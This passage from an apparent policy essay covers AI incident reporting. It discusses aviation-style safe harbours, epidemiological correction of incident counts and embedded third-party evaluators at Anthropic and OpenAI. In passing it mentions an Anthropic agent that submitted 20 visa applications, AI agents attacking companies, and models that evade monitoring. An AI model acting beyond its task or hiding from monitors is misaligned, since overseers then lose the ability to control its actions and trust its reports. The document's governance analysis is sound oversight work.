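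Aviation's wide reporting coverage would also carry over to AI. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for workers such as pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. They cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One channel supplies most of the reports, but air traffic staff alone contributed 7% of them and added detail to another 7%. In AI, the equivalent sources might be developers' employees, cloud providers, outside testers and companies that AI agents attack.

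Anonymity would be much harder for AI developers to keep than for flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so people would soon work out which one was behind an anonymous account of an agent that filed visa applications.

The protection itself might also fail. A pilot can tell whether the FAA has kept its promise not to suspend her licence. An AI developer fears a broad inquiry, which *Morton Salt* lets an agency open on very little evidence. If Congress barred the FTC from using a report as grounds for an investigation, the FTC could open the same investigation a month later, citing news coverage, and the company would struggle to prove that the report had caused it. A ban on using a report's contents as evidence would be easier to enforce.

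GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from some consequences if it reports early and candidly. It would combine them with mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigation of serious cases, and a duty to fix what went wrong. The administration may be moving in this direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. However, Emergent is a software vendor, and its report is weak evidence for so large a change.

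### Counting and ranking incidents

If developers did report freely, officials would have thousands of reports to sort. Raw totals mislead because they rise with the number of test runs, and a small event that spreads online can look more important than a serious one that nobody filmed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a remedy from epidemiologists, who are used to working with imperfect disease counts.

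One method corrects the count of a given type of incident in three steps. First, it estimates how many recent incidents nobody has reported yet. Reports of self-driving car incidents arrived 170 days late on average, so without this step the latest months would always look the safest. Second, it divides the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Third, it uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise comes from public attention and removes that part.

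The corrected rate helps to place each type of incident in one of six phases: no recorded cases, rare cases, rapid unchecked growth, a stable high level, a stable level under control, and rare cases under control. Each phase has suggested responses. For example, a rare type might call for closer monitoring, and a fast-growing one for compulsory reports or audits.

Abraham and colleagues tested the method on 75 self-driving car incidents between 2014 and 2025, because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. They compared a public database built from news stories with those official records and concluded that no such model can determine a phase by itself. They recommend that a panel of experts decide after reviewing the statistics. For fraud that uses deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), they had no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated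 use from how many programmers had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on GitHub.

The correction for publicity is the most relevant step for small incidents. If searches jump after a harmless leak while the underlying rate stays the same, the method should discount the jump. But when deepfake fraud increases, more people search for deepfakes, so the correction could also remove part of a real increase. The method also needs a series of similar incidents, so it can't show whether one viral leak matters. For frontier developers, the natural measure of use is the number of runs, which only the companies know. Officials could apply the method to agents only if companies regularly reported their runs, including those without incidents.

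Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions, categories, monitoring and reporting rules that governments and independent databases use, and found them inconsistent at nearly every stage. Nobody has settled whether a near miss is an incident, when an incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted could count as one incident, two (May and August) or 20.

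They also found that companies can't rely on software to catch every incident, citing a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. To make reports comparable, they propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, had earlier proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. This would address the gaps in coverage but not the disagreement about what to count.

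### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to regular inspection at a frontier developer is now a private arrangement. On 15 October 2026, six days after the White House mandate, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

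OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators might catch problems that a fire alarm misses, such as a model that evades monitoring without affecting anyone outside the developer. They can also publish their findings, whereas bank examiners' findings normally stay secret. A published report might have achieved more at Citigroup than years of private pressure did.

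METR's position at Anthropic is also weaker than a bank examiner's in other ways. The examiner at Citibank is there by law, and his agency can issue orders and fines. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and if METR's staff find something alarming, they can only tell the company and the public. Six people can read only a small fraction of hundreds of thousands of runs, so they depend on the company's own monitoring to know where to look.

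The disclosure problem also applies to evaluators. The FTC planned to send METR a demand too, and no federal law protects an evaluator's notes the way pilots' reports are protected. A company that expects the FTC to obtain those notes may keep its evaluators away from its worst incidents or narrow the scope of the next agreement.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which no regulator has publicly claimed to do. If its agreements with both companies allow, it could publish a comparison of how often similar incidents happen at each and how each responds. This would help outsiders judge whether an agency had singled out one of the companies.
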